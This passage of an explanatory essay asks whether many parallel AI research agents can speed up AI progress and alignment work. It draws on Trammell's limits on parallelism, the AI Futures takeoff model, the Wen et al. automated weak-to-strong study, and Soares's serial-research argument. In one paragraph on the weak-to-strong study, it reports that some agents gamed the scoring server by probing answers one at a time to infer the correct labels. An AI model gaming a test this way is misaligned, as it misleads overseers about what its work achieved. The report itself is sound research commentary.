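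In the third case, AI might improve, say, tenfold every year instead of threefold, but that rate wouldn't keep rising. Forecasters can't tell which case applies from how fast AI has improved in the past, because a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them.

Copies of an AI researcher may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor either. Copies are currently much less varied than a human team, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers could eventually make copies even more varied than a human team by training them differently. When AI takes over research,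 these advantages could produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling on parallel research, but they wouldn't remove it.

More chips don't remove the need to run some experiments one after another, because there are too many possible models to try all at once. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide which few experiments to run.

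Trammell proposes measuring how many agents can usefully work in parallel by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for the same period. The agents might try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or slow one another down, then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Starting every group from the same program would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

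The result would probably be too optimistic for research on the largest models. A small model trains quickly, so agents can run many experiments in a row. A team that can run a hundred rounds of experiments in a week on NanoGPT might finish only one in a month on a leading model.

### How one forecasting model treats parallel labor

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, limits the value of extra copies in a different way. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Coding labor counts only as its own square root (λ = 0.5). The model then combines coding with the chips available for experiments:

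experiments completed = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the contribution of chips, N is the contribution of coders after taking the square root, and w is the weight given to chips. C and N both start at 1. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and the project's median estimate is about −0.155. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input eventually limits the benefit of adding more of the other.

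For example, if chips and coders have equal weight, a millionfold increase in coders raises N to 1,000, and the company completes about 13 times as many experiments. With unlimited coders, it would complete about 87 times as many. The true limit is very uncertain. The project's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor is 2 times to about 200 times.

So this model does limit what extra coders can achieve, but the limit comes from a shortage of chips rather than the difficulty of dividing the work, and it applies only to coding. The model also multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, which improves as AI improves. In its fastest scenarios, this improvement alone makes each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. Trammell's objection matters less in those scenarios because they depend more on better researchers than on more of them.

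Better AI researchers still have to wait for models to train. The AI Futures Model left out the time needed to train models with newly discovered methods until the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added it, which made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allows for sequential steps that nobody has thought of. In a random quarter of Halstead's simulations, at least six months must pass between the full automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

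In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used an estimate by METR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In September, by contrast, Naam had estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

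A 1.7-fold acceleration is weak evidence about Trammell's ceiling, because a ceiling that limited progress to 20 times the old pace would have had no effect yet. The acceleration may also have come more from better models than from more copies.

### Nine agents on an alignment problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a small team of copies a complete research problem, which was how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and a stronger one for the smarter AI. The weak model labeled examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies people would prefer.

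The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak labels, and the best score is what the same model scores when trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% after another five days of work, which took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000.

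The 97% is the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score that the agents' method closed, not the student's accuracy. If the teacher had scored 60% and the best possible score had been 80%, the student would have scored 64.6% with the people's method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, which let them choose methods that happened to suit the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified hacked entries.

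### Vague directions and short experiments

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no suggestions, and its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially training the strong model on its own predictions. That team improved more slowly and ended at almost three times the human result, which would be somewhat under 69%.

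Wen and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' ideas by having Claude sort them into 11 families at each step and calculating the entropy of the mixture. For nine agents, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all use the same family, to 3.2 bits, when each uses a different one. Entropy stayed higher in the team whose agents had different starting points. There was only one team of each kind, but the result fits what other experiments have found about copies with similar contexts.

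More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but many were alike, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. When they could choose their own steps, they often ran a small experiment first and committed to a full one only if the idea held up. In terms of the table of research stages, copies did better when each interpreted its own results and chose its next step than when someone made those choices beforehand.

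The agents could go through many rounds because each training run took less than two hours. Five days is long enough for at least 60 runs in a row. If each run had taken two weeks, as it might for a much larger model, 60 in a row would have taken over two years.

The time each agent needs to run experiments and learn from them also limits how much a larger team could speed up the research. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But if 800 agents had split the 800 hours equally, each would have had one hour, which might not be enough to finish a single training run and would not be enough to learn from many rounds of results. The study didn't compare teams of different sizes, so it can't be used to estimate λ.

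### What transferred

The agents' best method also worked on two new kinds of problem, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, produced no significant improvement. According to Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original task, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show that the 97% method fails on large models. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

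Anthropic concludes that many cheap attempts might make up for a lack of research taste, and that checking results could become the main bottleneck. That seems reasonable for problems that can be scored automatically. Anthropic chose this problem because it had an automatic score, and notes that most alignment problems don't have one.

### Research that may need serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the most important alignment research can't be hurried by adding people. In *A note about differential technological development*, from 2022, Soares imagines that making an advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research:

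- 900 person-years come in separate five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time.
- The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, however many others want to help.

Forty people could finish this work in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and the other 36 each completing five of the short ones. A forty-first person wouldn't save any time, because the long pieces would still take 25 years. If advanced AI were 26 years away, a project that completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work would still be disastrous if it brought AI two years closer, because only 24 years would be left for the long pieces.

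Soares doesn't regard these numbers as realistic, but uses them to illustrate that some ideas seem to need one person to think for years, as Einstein did about general relativity. Other work is much easier to share. Soares's example is a large group of people studying how an AI thinks, which resembles the plan to divide a network into regions for agents to study. Work tends to be more parallel when it is closer to observing existing systems and more serial when it needs new concepts.

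One reply objects that engineering is usually much easier to share, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another commenter answers that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once someone has invented the right framework, huge numbers of engineers could help apply it.

Another reply is that people may not be able to tell in advance which research is the serial part. If a hundred small projects showed which theoretical question mattered most, they could save a theorist from spending ten years on the wrong one. The serial work would take just as long, but it would be more likely to be worth doing.

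### Ways to reorganize the work

In the online discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Brendan Long proposes having assistants take over a theorist's other tasks, from cooking to finding answers in unfamiliar fields. If such tasks take up half of the theorist's time, assistants can at most double the pace of the theory work. Copies of an agent could provide this kind of help cheaply, and could do more of it than human assistants, such as checking every calculation as the theorist writes it.

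Nathan Helm-Burger proposes forming a hundred or a thousand small teams with varied skills, in the hope that about 1% succeed. If the teams' chances were independent, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But the person who asked the question replies that this just runs many serial projects side by side. If every workable approach takes ten years, a thousand teams still need ten years. They finish sooner only if some approaches are much shorter than others and one team happens to choose a short one.

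Agents could shorten the serial part by thinking faster. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a theorist would do 25 years of the theorist's thinking in six months. Soares's argument is about people, so it doesn't rule this out, but it implies that a company that wants to solve such a problem quickly should use its chips to run a few fast agents rather than many slow ones. Nobody has shown that an agent can develop a single line of thought for the equivalent of 25 years, which would require it to keep compressing its own notes.

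The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence that theoretical work can go quickly, but those agents had an exact statement to settle and a human strategy to build on. The nine agents in the alignment study also had a precise target, the percentage of the gap recovered. Soares is concerned with work that comes before anyone can write down such a target, and neither result tests whether agents can do that work.

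Another reply to Soares is that a complete theory may not be necessary. Researchers could develop practical methods that are good enough for the next generation of AI, then use that generation to help with the one after. Many copies could contribute at every step. But the steps have to happen in order, because each generation must be trained and checked before anyone can safely rely on its help. The plan also works only if the safety methods stay ahead of the models' abilities.

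Soares also observes that scientific fields often advance by building on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, taught those ideas but less attached to them, finds a better starting point. Adding copies of an AI can't easily substitute for a new generation, because the copies all learned the same ideas in the same training. A company that wants a fresh view might have to wait while it trains a new model.
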